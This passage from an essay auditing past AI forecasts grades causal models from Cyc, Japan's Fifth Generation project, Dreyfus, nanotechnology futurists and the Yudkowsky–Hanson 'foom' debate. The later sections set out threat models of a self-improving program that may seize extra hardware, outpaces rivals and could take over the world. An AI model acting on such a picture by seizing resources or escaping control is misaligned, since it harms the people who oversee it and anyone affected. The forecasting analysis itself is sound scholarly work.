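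| 2023 | About 30 million assertions | 2,000 person-years, $200 million | Lenat died in August |

The first row comes from Lenat's *CYC* (1995), which said the project was approaching the point where reading could take over. His 2001 dates relied on internet volunteers, who never came in the numbers he expected. *Methods of Rule Acquisition in the TextLearner System* (Curtis, Baxter and colleagues, 2009) described a prototype built on Cyc that tried to learn from text. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc was ready for commercial use. Yet *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021), a brochure from Cycorp, the company Lenat had formed to continue the project, still called natural language understanding "The Next Frontier". The totals in the last row come from Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025).

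Cyc did work as a reasoning program. It could show, step by step, why Earth cannot run a marathon. A 1995 prototype searched personnel records for impossible entries, such as employees hired before they were born. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* lists the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic among Cyc's clients. At the clinic, Cyc helped doctors turn English questions about heart surgery into database queries. But it never read widely without help or did research of its own, and Cycorp published so little that outsiders had trouble judging what else Cyc could do.

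The totals allow a direct check of the second stage. The staff added about 10,000 assertions per person-year up to 1995, and an average of about 15,000 from then until 2023. If Cyc had started to learn mostly by itself, the figure should have risen many times over. The cost of an assertion did fall from about $5 before 2010 to about $0.70 after 2015, but this may be because business rules that a client has already written down are easier to enter.

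Cyc also passed Lenat's original threshold of "about a million" concepts, growing from 100,000 in 1995 to about 1.5 million by 2017. Defenders can still say that he set the threshold too low and that perhaps 100 million concepts would have been enough. In that case his estimate was wrong, and nobody has evidence for a better one.

Lenat's private odds of success were lower than his public dates suggested. The profile *Doug Lenat* opens with his remark that anyone offered a 2 to 10% chance of dramatically changing the world should take it. He also wrote in 1995 that he had begun with little chance of success but saw no alternative. If 10% was his real probability, the project's failure gives him a Brier score of 0.01, which is very good. He gave no such warning with his dates for the later stages, so a grader should score those as published.

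### Learning to read without the hand-built base

Lenat's argument for entering knowledge by hand depended on his claim that "statistics, colocation, and frequency do not resolve" questions such as what a pronoun refers to. In his example, "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", readers know that "they" means the police. When "advocated" replaces "feared", readers know that "they" means the demonstrators.

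Researchers later collected pairs like this into a test called the Winograd Schema Challenge. By 2019, programs built on networks trained on large text collections answered more than 90% of the questions correctly. Some of the sentences were already online, and a program can pass the test and still make foolish mistakes elsewhere. Even so, these programs had no hand-built base and did what Lenat had said statistics could not do.

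Another reason Panton and colleagues doubted that programs could learn common sense from text was that writers leave out what everyone knows, such as the fact that people who die stay dead. Lenat's staff worked hard to enter this kind of unstated knowledge. But a network that learns to predict text can pick up the rule from ordinary writing, because writers rarely describe a character doing everyday things after dying.

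Lenat and Feigenbaum were right that the more a system knows, the faster it learns. An untrained network needs enormous amounts of text, while a trained language model can often pick up a new task from a few examples. But they were wrong to conclude that a program starting with very little could not get through the slow early part by itself. Programs did so once developers had enough text and computing power to make slow learning practical. Lenat and Feigenbaum had considered this possibility ("If only our neural net were big enough") and dismissed it.

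In 1995 Lenat asked whether applications would really need Cyc, and said that experience would settle the question. According to *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, researchers still have no conclusive answer. For several of the uses Lenat listed, the answer seems to be no. He expected Cyc to help word processors notice that someone had typed "sock" for "dock", to draft routine email and to correct speech recognition, and software now does all three without it.

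### Japan's Fifth Generation project

American companies had founded MCC partly because they feared Japan's Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982. Shapiro (1992), writing as the project ended, quoted its aim as building hardware and software for "Knowledge Information Processing". Programmers would express knowledge in formal logic, and computers with many processors would quickly draw conclusions from it. The project's driver was therefore the speed of logical inference, whereas Lenat's was the amount of knowledge.

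Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993) puts the project's cost at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and its staff at around 100 young engineers. According to the IPSJ Computer Museum, they built five models of machine, one of which had 512 processors. But the project ended in 1992 without the intelligent applications whose promise had made it famous. The New York Times' *'Fifth Generation' Became Japan's Lost Generation* (1992) counted the training of hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers among its benefits.

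Treleaven (1992), in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, called the project a major success for its influence on Japanese software research and on how governments organize joint projects. Critics said relying only on logic had been a mistake. Treleaven answered that the planners had no alternative, since neural networks were "a good seven years away". This is a reasonable defence of their decision, but not of the causal mechanism they assumed, because fast inference did not produce the expected abilities.

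Lenat and Feigenbaum's theory explains the result quite well, since a fast reasoning machine can do little with little knowledge. Cyc then tested the other half of the theory. Its staff gave it far more knowledge and more than a thousand specialized reasoning programs, but it still did not start to read. Nobody ran a knowledge base of Cyc's size on hardware designed for logic, but more speed probably would not have helped, since by the 2010s ordinary computers were much faster than the Japanese machines.

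### Goertzel's combined architectures

By the 2000s, many people working on general AI doubted that any single method would be enough. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers behind the AGI-09 survey, designed a system called Novamente and then an open-source relative, OpenCog, which appeared in 2008. OpenCog stored knowledge in a network of linked items. One component used a kind of probabilistic logic to draw uncertain conclusions from these items, another evolved small programs by keeping the variants that worked best, and a third allocated processing time among the items. Goertzel expected the components to help one another when they got stuck. For instance, if the program-evolving component faced too many possibilities, the logic could rule some of them out. Other designers of the period, such as Stan Franklin with his LIDA architecture, also combined separate modules for perception, memory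 and action.

In 2006 Goertzel gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity (If We Really, Really Try)", in which he argued that a well-funded effort might be enough to build human-level AI in about a decade. His plan depended on funding, though people sometimes treat it as a failed prediction for 2016. For years his teams worked on small budgets. In 2017 a company he led, SingularityNET, raised about $36 million by selling digital tokens. Someone who thinks that sum was enough could count the ten years from 2017, so that they end in 2027. A grader needs to decide what "well-funded" means before grading the forecast.

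The respondents to the AGI-09 survey agreed with Goertzel about combining methods, but expected much less from extra money.

Goertzel had expected designers to work out the main components and their connections beforehand, and the history since then counts against this part of his model. Developers made most of their progress by training a single network design on more and more data, and a division of labour developed inside the network during training. They added separate tools later.

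### McCarthy's undatable breakthroughs

John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, had promoted logic and common-sense knowledge since the 1950s, but he disagreed with Lenat about what AI still needed. Lenat and Feigenbaum had written, "We already have plenty of theories about mechanisms of intelligence". In "What is Artificial Intelligence?", a set of questions and answers last revised in 2007, McCarthy wrote that a few people expected human-level AI to come from more programs of the existing kind and vast collections of facts, but that most researchers thought it needed new fundamental ideas, so nobody could predict when it would arrive.

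A simple calculation shows why McCarthy's model gives no date. Suppose that breakthroughs come at random, once every 15 years on average. If AI needs only one more, the chance of getting it within ten years is:

1 − e^(−10/15) ≈ 49%

If AI needs four more ideas, the chance that all of them come within ten years is about 0.5%. Nobody knows how many ideas are missing or how often they come, so a forecast should allow for almost any date.

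The model also implies that a project that only adds facts, or only buys faster machines, will stall. It implies that progress will have long quiet periods and sudden jumps, which should surprise even experts. McCarthy's argument doesn't imply that AI is far away, so a sceptic who says "we need breakthroughs, so this will take at least fifty years" has added an estimate that the argument doesn't support.

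Cyc's history fits the first prediction. The record since 2010 is more mixed. The transformer was a new idea, but much of its advantage came from large training runs, which developers could plan, so some of the progress was more predictable than McCarthy's model implies. He also thought that the computers of about 1977 would have been fast enough if anyone had known how to program them. A 1-MIPS machine from that time is about four million times too slow to run DeepSeek-R1 at 50 tokens a second. This doesn't prove him wrong, because someone may yet find a method that needs far less computation, but no known method comes close.

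### Dreyfus on skill and context

Hubert Dreyfus, who had criticized symbolic AI since 1965, restated his case in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), a new edition of his 1972 book with an introduction that discussed Cyc at length. He divided the problem of common sense into three parts: how to organize everyday knowledge so that a program can draw conclusions from it, how to turn skills into statements of fact, and how to find the knowledge relevant to a particular situation.

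Hubert Dreyfus developed his account of skill with his brother Stuart. A learner driver changes gear at the speed the instructor names. With practice she also listens to the engine, and eventually she changes gear without following any rule. An engineer who asks for her rules will get the ones she used as a beginner. On this view, people often did not hold the knowledge Lenat wanted as statements, so interviews could not bring it out.

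The argument about context is that rules for applying facts lead to a regress. A fact such as "you can see people's noses but not their hearts" has exceptions, including surgery and darkness. A programmer can write a rule for when the fact applies, but that rule also has exceptions and needs another rule, and so on. People avoid this because they are already in a situation and see what matters in it.

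Lenat tried to address the problem by attaching each assertion to one or more contexts in which it held, and by treating most assertions as true only by default. By 2010 Cyc had more than 20,000 contexts, and trained staff could need several minutes to choose the right one for a new fact. This is roughly the difficulty Dreyfus had described. Cyc, the largest attempt in history, did not finish the job, though this doesn't prove that the job is impossible in principle.

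These arguments largely don't apply to trained networks, because a network can learn a skill from examples even if no expert can state the rules. A transformer also learns how much each word in a passage should affect how it processes the others, which gives it a practical way to pick out what is relevant.

Dreyfus knew that neural networks were different and had a separate argument about them. He thought a network would generalize as people do only if it had human needs and emotions and a humanlike body. Otherwise it might learn the wrong pattern. He retold a story, probably a legend, about an army network that seemed to recognize tanks in photographs but had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones.

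Networks do make such mistakes. But language models handle metaphors, jokes and unfamiliar requests much as people do, even though they have no bodies and feel no hunger. One reason may be that people wrote their training text and rated their answers, so the networks could learn from human judgements of what matters. If this is the explanation, Dreyfus was partly right, because the judgement still came from people. He was wrong that a machine would need a human-like life to acquire it.

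| Link | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI needs a great deal of common-sense knowledge (Lenat and Feigenbaum) | Held | The leading models absorb it from text |
| About a million concepts are enough for learning by reading to take over (Lenat and Feigenbaum) | Failed | Cyc passed this number and people still had to add most of its knowledge |
| Programs can't learn to read well without a hand-built base (Lenat and Feigenbaum) | Failed | Language models did |
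| Fast logical inference leads to intelligent applications (Fifth Generation) | Failed | The machines worked but the applications did not follow |
| Ten years of well-funded work on a combined architecture might be enough (Goertzel) | Not yet testable | The funding was small or came late |
| More facts and programs of the existing kind won't be enough (McCarthy) | Held | Progress came from different methods |
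| Written rules can't capture skill and context (Dreyfus) | Held in part | The largest attempt fell short, but this doesn't prove impossibility |
| Networks need human-like needs and bodies to generalize as people do (Dreyfus) | Failed | Models trained on human text do so in many areas |

### Proof checkers and the defenders' reply

Shortly before his death, Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that developers should join language models to a reasoning engine such as Cyc to make the models' answers easier to trust. PlanetKR's *Douglas B. Lenat*, a notice to researchers in the field, quotes Marcus as saying that Lenat "never completely succeeded" but had shown part of the way. Defenders of symbolic AI now have a good deal of evidence for such combinations. Language models write and run code to get exact answers, and they search databases and the web. AI systems proved famous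 conjectures in 2026, and several of the proofs came with versions for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated axioms and earlier results.

DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) combined a hand-written program for geometric deduction with a trained language model that suggested extra points and lines to draw. The program solved 14 of 30 problems from mathematical olympiads by itself. With the model's suggestions for the harder problems, it solved 25.

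Lean has something like Cyc's knowledge base, a shared library of more than 200,000 theorems that its users have built largely by hand. AI systems draw on it when they write new proofs. Hand entry works here because mathematical definitions are exact and theorems have no exceptions for contributors to record.

This evidence supports the claim that explicit, checkable reasoning is valuable, which Lenat and Feigenbaum shared with most symbolic researchers. But their forecast was more specific. They expected people to write down common sense first, and machines to become able to read afterwards. Developers instead trained networks that could read, then gave them proof checkers and other formal tools. These networks now do much of the translation from ordinary language into logic that Lenat had thought would require Cyc.

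## Forecasts based on nanotechnology

Several futurists included molecular nanotechnology in their AI forecasts, although in 1990 it existed only as a set of designs. Computers, brains and written facts already existed, so forecasters could at least measure how fast people were improving or recording them. Some futurists were nevertheless more confident about when nanotechnology would arrive than about when AI would. They expected it to supply enormous computing power, or tiny robots that could scan a brain from inside. Yudkowsky feared its use as a weapon and wanted people to build AI first.

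### Drexler's machines

The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularized nanotechnology in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He worked out the physics in an MIT thesis supervised by Marvin Minsky, and then in the technical book *Nanosystems* (Drexler 1992). He proposed machines that hold a reactive molecule at the tip of a tiny arm and press it against a spot specified by a program, so that a chemical bond forms there.

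MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* (1997) explains how such an arm might build diamond. Hydrogen atoms cover the surface of a diamond and keep it from reacting. One tool, tipped with carbon atoms that bond strongly to hydrogen, pulls off two neighbouring hydrogen atoms. Another tool then places a pair of carbon atoms on the exposed spots.

An assembler is a programmable machine of this kind that can also build copies of itself. According to Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Drexler's smallest design had about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms. If it placed a million atoms a second, it would need about 19 billion years to make 12 grams of diamond alone. But at that rate it could copy itself in 20 seconds, and if every copy did the same, together they would weigh more than 12 grams after 55 doublings, or about 18 minutes.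 Heat and shortages of raw material would slow this down, but the scheme would be impractical without copying.

An assembler also has to be extremely accurate. Drexler's smallest design tolerates one error in 100 million operations, which means 0.2 errors per copy if each atom takes one operation. MIT Technology Review gives error rates of one in 100 for very good chemical synthesis and perhaps one in 10,000 for ribosomes, which build proteins in living cells. Each copy would contain 200,000 errors at the rate for chemical synthesis and 2,000 at the rate for ribosomes.

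### The dispute with Smalley

In September 2001, the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley attacked the idea in Scientific American. He argued that a chemical reaction involves about a dozen atoms at once, and that a machine controlling them all would need more fingers than the space could hold. He also argued that the fingers would stick to whatever they were moving. Drexler (2001) made the opposite case in the same issue, in *Machine-Phase Nanotechnology*.

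Drexler replied that the mechanical arms he proposed had no such fingers. Each arm would carry a reactive molecule to the right position, where ordinary chemical forces would complete the reaction. He pointed to ribosomes, which already build proteins under genetic instructions. In letters that Chemical & Engineering News published in 2003, Smalley answered that ribosomes and enzymes need water and can't make materials such as steel or silicon crystals. He didn't believe that pushing molecules together in a vacuum would control reactions as well as enzymes do.

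Calculations supported Drexler's claims about some individual reactions. In 2003 a Japanese group also used the tip of an atomic-force microscope to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put one back. But nobody had combined such steps into a working machine. Even a supporter, Chris Phoenix, wrote in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* that earlier theory gave "only incomplete and fragmentary answers" about practical use.

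In *A Matter of Size* (2006), a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed molecular manufacturing. It accepted that theorists could calculate what such systems might do, but found no reliable way to predict the speeds, error rates and efficiencies that engineers would reach, or which research would lead to them. It recommended funding experiments that could test the theory.

Twenty years later, nobody has built a general-purpose assembler. Chemists have made many simpler molecular machines, and three of them shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. In 2013 David Leigh's group built one that moved along a molecular track and joined three amino acids in a set order. It took hours to add each one, while a ribosome adds several a second. Physicists can place single phosphorus atoms in silicon to make transistors, but they work slowly and on flat surfaces. Biochemists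 now design new proteins with the help of AI programs, though molecular engineering has not yet done much for AI.

### A computer the size of a sugar cube

Drexler's designs included a mechanical computer in which tiny rods with knobs slide past or block one another. Robert Freitas's *Nanomedicine, Volume I* describes such rods as parts of a computer running at about a billion cycles a second. Drexler calculated that such a computer could carry out 10¹⁶ instructions a second for each watt of power. According to MIT Technology Review, molecular manufacturing would allow a computer the size of a sugar cube to carry out 10¹⁸ instructions a second.

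Bostrom (1998), in *Singularity*, a mailing-list post, used a computer of this kind to avoid the problem of writing AI software:

1. Someone builds a general assembler before 2050.
2. Nanotechnology makes it possible to upload people, meaning to copy their brains into computers.
3. A nanocomputer the size of a sugar cube has a million times the power of a brain, so an upload lives through more than 2,000 years in a day.
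4. The uploads use this time to design better computers, and they run molecular laboratories at similar speeds.

He concluded that superintelligence would come no later than uploading and might come earlier. The argument is neat because it doesn't require anyone to understand intelligence, but its third step is doubtful. An upload copies brain tissue, which takes more computing than the efficient programs Moravec had in mind. A computer a million times faster than Moravec's estimate for the brain would perform 10²⁰ operations a second. Using the 2008 roadmap's figure of 10¹⁸ for tracking the firing of each neuron, that computer could simulate 100 days of brain activity in a day. Using the roadmap's figure of 10²² for tracking the electrical state of each part of a neuron, it could simulate about 14 minutes in a day.

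AI developers reached this much computing power without nanotechnology. By 2025, xAI's data centre in Memphis had about 200,000 chips, each capable of roughly 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, or 2 × 10²⁰ in total. It occupies a former factory and needs a few hundred megawatts. Drexler's figures imply that a nanocomputer could match that speed on about 20 kilowatts. Nanotechnology would have made the computing far cheaper, but companies were willing to pay the higher price.

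MIT Technology Review had also warned that chipmakers would have to move beyond lithography, the printing of circuits with light, in about a decade to keep hardware improving at the same pace. The pace slowed somewhat, but manufacturers still use lithography in 2026, with light of a much shorter wavelength.

### Robots in the capillaries

Kurzweil (2005), in *The singularity is near*, expected nanotechnology to supply information about the brain. He predicted that in the 2020s billions of robots no larger than blood cells would travel through the brain's capillaries, record nearby neurons and send the results wirelessly to computers. The route makes sense because nearly every neuron lies within a few hundredths of a millimetre of a capillary. The robots would still have to cross the capillary walls, which keep most substances out of the brain, or sense the neurons through them.

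Kurzweil's forecast that a living person could be uploaded by the end of the 2030s depended on something like these robots. His forecast of human-level AI in 2029 did not require them, though they would help, because he thought researchers could also learn the brain's principles from other kinds of scanning. Bostrom's 2000 paper had described a different method, in which tiny machines take apart a frozen brain and record every connection. Bostrom credited this method to nanotechnology researchers and called it the more "science-fiction-like" of his two routes to the software.

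No robot can yet travel through the brain's capillaries and scan it from inside. Engineers have steered magnetic capsules through animals' blood vessels, but the capsules are much too wide for a capillary and carry drugs instead of sensors. Kurzweil's deadline is the end of the 2020s, and nothing now under development looks close to meeting it. This does little to weaken his 2029 forecast for AI, since developers have made their progress without detailed brain scans.

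The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied to Kurzweil's book in *The Singularity Is Far*. He accepted that people might have molecular robots, superintelligent AI and uploading "a century hence", but thought all three were less likely than commonly supposed. An auditor should judge the three separately, because so far his caution looks well founded for the robots and uploading, but much less so for AI.

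### Yudkowsky's deadline

Few forecasts of the period state their assumptions as openly as *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000). Yudkowsky estimated when each technology would arrive at the current rate of progress if none of the others came first. He gave 2010 or earlier for nanotechnology, 2020 for AI and 2040 for uploading. He expected nanotechnology to lead quickly to a war that might kill everyone, so he proposed to finish an AI first, by 2010 and preferably by 2005. He thought extra money and effort could speed up AI research fairly easily, but that uploading was too far behind to arrive before nanotechnology. He was about twenty when he wrote the plan, and he later told readers to treat anything he had written up to 2001 as someone else's work.

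He had given similar dates on a mailing list in March 1999. A reply by another member, den Otter (1999), preserves them. In October 2000 the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, published its own estimate.

| Text | Nanotechnology | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, March 1999 | War before 2015, and 2003 at the earliest | 2020, and 2006 at the earliest |
| *The Plan to Singularity*, 2000 to 2001 | Even chance by 2012, later moved to 2010 or earlier | 2020 at the current rate, with a target of 2005 to 2010 |
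| Singularity Institute, October 2000 | Not given | 2005 to 2020, probably about 2008 or 2010 |

The plan gave 2005 and 2010 as target dates, not as the most likely ones. Months later, the institute considered 2010 one of the two most likely years. Yudkowsky explained that a better understanding of self-improving AI had reduced the resources he thought it would need. That may fully explain the change, but an auditor should look closely at the evidence when a forecaster badly needs something by a certain year and then predicts it for that year.

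Later accounts can distort these texts. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a satirical post, reports that Yudkowsky forecast a more than 70% chance that nanotechnology would cause human extinction. In the 1999 message, he gave humanity "no more than a 30% chance of making it" but did not attribute all the remaining risk to nanotechnology.

Some members of the list wanted nanotechnology to come before AI. Den Otter was almost certain that a fully rational AI would kill everyone, and thought people would have a fighting chance against nanotechnology if they could escape into space. Yudkowsky replied that anyone who survived nanotechnology would still face a greater-than-human intelligence sooner or later. Bostrom argued similarly in 2002 that early superintelligence could help people defend themselves against nanotechnology, while early nanotechnology would do little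 to make superintelligence safer.

Unusually for the period, Yudkowsky gave probabilities: 95% that nanotechnology would arrive between 2002 and 2020, and 65% that it would arrive between 2007 and 2015. It arrived in neither window, so his Brier scores are 0.90 and 0.42, both worse than the 0.25 he would have scored by saying 50%. He had moved his dates earlier because of reported breakthroughs and large new investments. However, much of the US government's new nanotechnology money went to research on materials, chemistry and smaller electronic parts, which shared a name with Drexler's proposal but did little to bring assemblers closer.

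Specialists' forecasts were no better. In 2005, a group of nanotechnology advocates writing on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies declined to say when human-level AI might arrive because they were not experts on it, but did "feel safe" in stating that general-purpose molecular manufacturing was likely within ten years.

| Link | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology arrives between 2002 and 2020 (Yudkowsky) | Failed | Nobody has built an assembler |
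| General-purpose molecular manufacturing within ten years of 2005 (nanotechnology advocates) | Failed | The ten years ended in 2015 |
| Assemblers will never work (Smalley) | Not yet testable | None exists, but no one has shown that they are impossible |
| Hardware needs a replacement for lithography by about 2007 to keep up its pace (MIT Technology Review) | Held in part | The pace slowed, but lithography kept improving |
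| Tiny robots scan living brains in the 2020s (Kurzweil) | Not yet testable | The decade has three years left, and no prototype is close |
| An assembler before 2050 leads to superintelligence through uploading (Bostrom) | Not yet testable | The first step has not happened |
| Nanotechnology comes before AI at the current rate (Yudkowsky) | Not yet testable | Neither has fully arrived, but AI is far ahead |

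### The cost of depending on a second technology

Suppose a forecaster gives nanotechnology a 30% chance of arriving by some date, and AI a 60% chance of arriving by then if nanotechnology does. If AI can't arrive without nanotechnology, its chance is 0.3 × 0.6, or 18%. Suppose there is also an independent route to AI that doesn't use nanotechnology and has a 50% chance of success. The chance that at least one route succeeds is 1 − 0.82 × 0.5, or 59%. If nanotechnology fails to appear, the chance of AI falls from 18% to zero in the first forecast, but only from 59% to 50% in the second.

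In Bostrom's 1998 post, every step after the assembler depends on it. His forecasts as a whole don't depend on nanotechnology, because he expected fast computers from Moore's law and thought the software might come from ordinary neuroscience. Yudkowsky's AI didn't need nanotechnology either, since he thought it could run on Blue Gene, the supercomputer IBM was then planning. Without the threat of a nanotechnological war, he lost his main reason for hurrying, but this didn't affect his mechanism for AI, a program that improves itself.

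Moravec wrote in 1998 that molecular and quantum computers would matter sooner or later, but that "humanlike robots are likely to arrive without their help". He relied on working prototypes in company laboratories, which suggested that existing chip-making methods would last about another decade. He was wrong about the quantum-interference components he expected next, but his forecast needed only cheaper computing, not any particular component. If his causal model had required quantum interference, it would have failed even though the computing power arrived.

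A forecaster deserves less credit when such a broad link holds, because it excludes fewer outcomes. Saying only that engineers will find a way predicts very little. Moravec's version was still worth testing because he specified a price, an amount of computing power and a date.

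## Forecasts based on self-improving programs

Yudkowsky expected a program to do most of the work of designing itself, so his AI needed neither a scanned brain nor nanotechnology. The statistician I. J. Good had published the basic argument in 1965, and *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) starts from it. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better ones, which could design better ones still. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

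The argument does not specify how much better each machine would be than the one that designed it. If the first machine designs one that is 10% better, the next manages 1%, and the next 0.1%, the total improvement is only about 11%. The philosopher David Chalmers stated the missing premise, that an increase in a designer's intelligence has to produce an equal increase in the intelligence of what it designs. Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the idea's leading defenders have not adequately supported growth assumptions like this one.

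Good also set a very high threshold for self-improvement, since his machine already surpasses every human. Later forecasters lowered it. Vinge thought human-equivalent machines would soon lead to better ones, and Yudkowsky thought self-improvement could start below human level.

### Yudkowsky's version

In an essay he last revised in 2001, Yudkowsky asked what would happen to the eighteen-month doubling of computing power when computers did the research. By 2008 he considered this approach naive, because he now expected the largest gains to come from a program that rewrites its own methods of thinking. The Singularity Institute wanted to build such a program, a "seed AI", and in 2006 it asked for money on its website to do so.

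In late 2008 he debated the idea with Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, reprint the posts along with a live debate from 2011. "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for a fast rise in one AI's ability. His causal model had six steps:

1. A small team discovers a few deep principles of intelligence and builds a program on them.
2. The team improves the program until it can usefully improve itself.
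3. Each improvement makes the program better at finding the next.
4. The program needs little new hardware, though it may rent or seize more.
5. The improvements stay inside the program, so rivals fall behind.
6. Within weeks or hours, the program is far more capable than anyone.

In these forecasts, the program's own skill at designing AI drives progress. In 2011 Yudkowsky estimated that about ten insights were still missing. He also guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind of roughly human ability. By then he had given up the precise dates of his earlier plan and said that nobody knew which decade AI would arrive in, so an audit can grade little in his model besides its causal links.

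### Why he expected a sudden rise

Suppose each improvement leads, on average, to *k* further improvements. If *k* is 0.5, then 100 improvements lead to 50 more, then 25, and the total never exceeds 200. If *k* is 0.9, the limit is 1,000. If *k* is greater than 1, the total keeps growing until the program runs out of things to improve.

Yudkowsky took *k* from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of neutrons each neutron leads to. In the first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly only because some neutrons emerge after a delay. Without the delay, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same *k*.

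The time each round takes matters just as much for AI. If every round of research makes a program 20% better, its ability doubles in about four rounds. That takes four days if each round is an overnight code edit, but almost two years if each round requires six months of experiments and training. Yudkowsky was mostly thinking of code edits, while developers in 2026 still make their largest improvements by training new models.

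Yudkowsky knew of programs that had improved themselves and then stopped. An optimizing compiler, which makes other programs run faster, can process its own code, but it gains speed only once. Eurisko, which Lenat wrote before Cyc, improved some of its own rules for discovering rules, made a few more changes and then stopped making progress. Yudkowsky thought these programs were too weak to keep improving.

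He expected a stronger program either to stall in the same way or to take off. His simplest model compares two equations, where *y* is ability, *t* is time and *m* is a constant:

constant outside effort: y = m × t

effort that grows with ability: dy/dt = m × y, so y = e^(m × t)

The first gives a straight line and the second gives exponential growth. Human knowledge seemed to grow roughly exponentially even though human brains stayed the same. He reasoned that if the researchers' minds improved too, growth should be faster than exponential. A gradual rise would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he considered unlikely.

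His evidence that returns would not diminish too soon came from evolution. The human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and natural selection did not need exponentially more time for each step towards it. Hanson was not persuaded, and replied that dozens of factors speed one another up in real economies, yet the total usually grows exponentially. Someone who writes equations for two of these factors and leaves out diminishing returns can easily get explosive growth.

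Hanson's objection seems right about the equations, which Yudkowsky did not trust for numerical predictions. Evolution is also a poor guide to engineering, because engineers can look for the easiest improvements first and then run out of them. The scaling laws show steep diminishing returns to computing power when the method is held fixed, so they don't measure how hard it is to keep finding better methods.

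### Insight or accumulated content

Hanson began the debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to improve its tools in secret, use them to make better tools, and eventually take over most industries. He thought the engineer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. Six years later the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team did not become radically more productive, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

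Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools had left the engineers' brains unchanged, so the loop was never complete. He pointed instead to the arrival of humans, whose brains gave them a sudden advantage over every other species. In a 2008 comment thread on Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggested that our ancestors may have lacked one big innovation as well as many small ones, whereas AI researchers might already have all the big ones and still need the small ones. The evolutionary record is consistent with both Yudkowsky's account and Hanson's.

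Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most sharply over Cyc. Hanson found Lenat's theory plausible and admired the size of his knowledge base. Yudkowsky said he would not fear Cyc even if a million programmers worked on it and it ran on a computer the size of the moon. He proposed replacing all the English names in a program with random strings to see what it could still do. He argued that Deep Blue would play chess as well as before, while Cyc could do almost nothing. Hanson objected that a person whose words were all replaced couldn't hold a conversation either.

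### One program or a whole economy

Yudkowsky thought the barriers between different AI designs would keep improvements local. Even if two copies of the same program saw an apple for the first time, each would form its own concept of it, so neither could directly use what the other had learned. At conferences on general AI, he saw designs so different that he could hardly imagine them exchanging anything.

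Hanson replied that new technologies usually start in many incompatible forms and then settle on a few standards. He argued that standards make it easier to copy rivals and buy parts from them, so he expected many AIs, their owners and their suppliers to improve together. He also thought brain emulation was slightly more likely than designed AI to come first, while Yudkowsky expected designed AI first.

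Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about speed partly because they measured ability differently. Hanson used something like economic output and estimated that one AI would need to grow by twenty orders of magnitude, about sixty doublings, to take over the world. To do this in a week, it would have to double every three hours. Yudkowsky said the team would first spend some years getting the program to the critical point. From there, he said, it would need to improve by two to six orders of magnitude to reach nanotechnology, and his argument would still hold if this took two years.

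Growth of six orders of magnitude in two years is about twenty doublings, or one every five weeks. Yudkowsky reports that Hanson predicted the world economy would double every month to a year once machines do the work. The slow end of the self-improvement forecast is therefore close to the fast end of Hanson's. At those speeds, the main disagreement is whether the growth happens in one program or across the economy.

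### Whether hardware or software is the limit

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examined a common argument that cheap hardware would lead to human-level AI within about two decades. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post about their talk, Sandberg explained how the speed of an intelligence explosion depends on what researchers run out of.

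If hardware is the limit, someone will build the first human-level AI as soon as a large project can barely afford to run it. The project will have little computing power left for extra copies, so AI capability will at first rise no faster than hardware improves. If software is the limit, computers will keep getting cheaper while researchers look for the right program. When they find it, they can immediately run many copies, or very fast ones. Suppose a project could afford to run one copy in 2030, but the software isn't ready until 2060. If the price of computing halves every two years, the same budget will then pay for about 33,000 copies.

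Optimists about software should therefore expect AI to come early and improve gradually, while pessimists should expect it to come late and improve suddenly. Sandberg thought it was hard to make a coherent case for a late but smooth rise, which should trouble sceptics who find distant dates reassuring.

The post gives some reasons to think software was limiting AI progress. Hardware had improved about a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, without an equally radical improvement in AI. Many research steps have to be done in sequence, so 10,000 people working for a year probably can't replace 1,000 people working for ten.

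Later progress looks more like the hardware case, since the best models have come from companies that spend as much on computing as they can. But the argument leaves out the difference between training a model and running it. DeepSeek-R1 runs at about 4 × 10¹² operations a second, and xAI's data centre in Memphis can do about 2 × 10²⁰, enough in theory for 50 million copies. Even if the chips reached only 1% of that speed, the data centre could run 500,000. A company that trains a human-level AI of this size will be able to run many copies as soon as training ends. The copies may still have to wait for computing power, because they need it to test their ideas and train their successors.

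### How the links turned out

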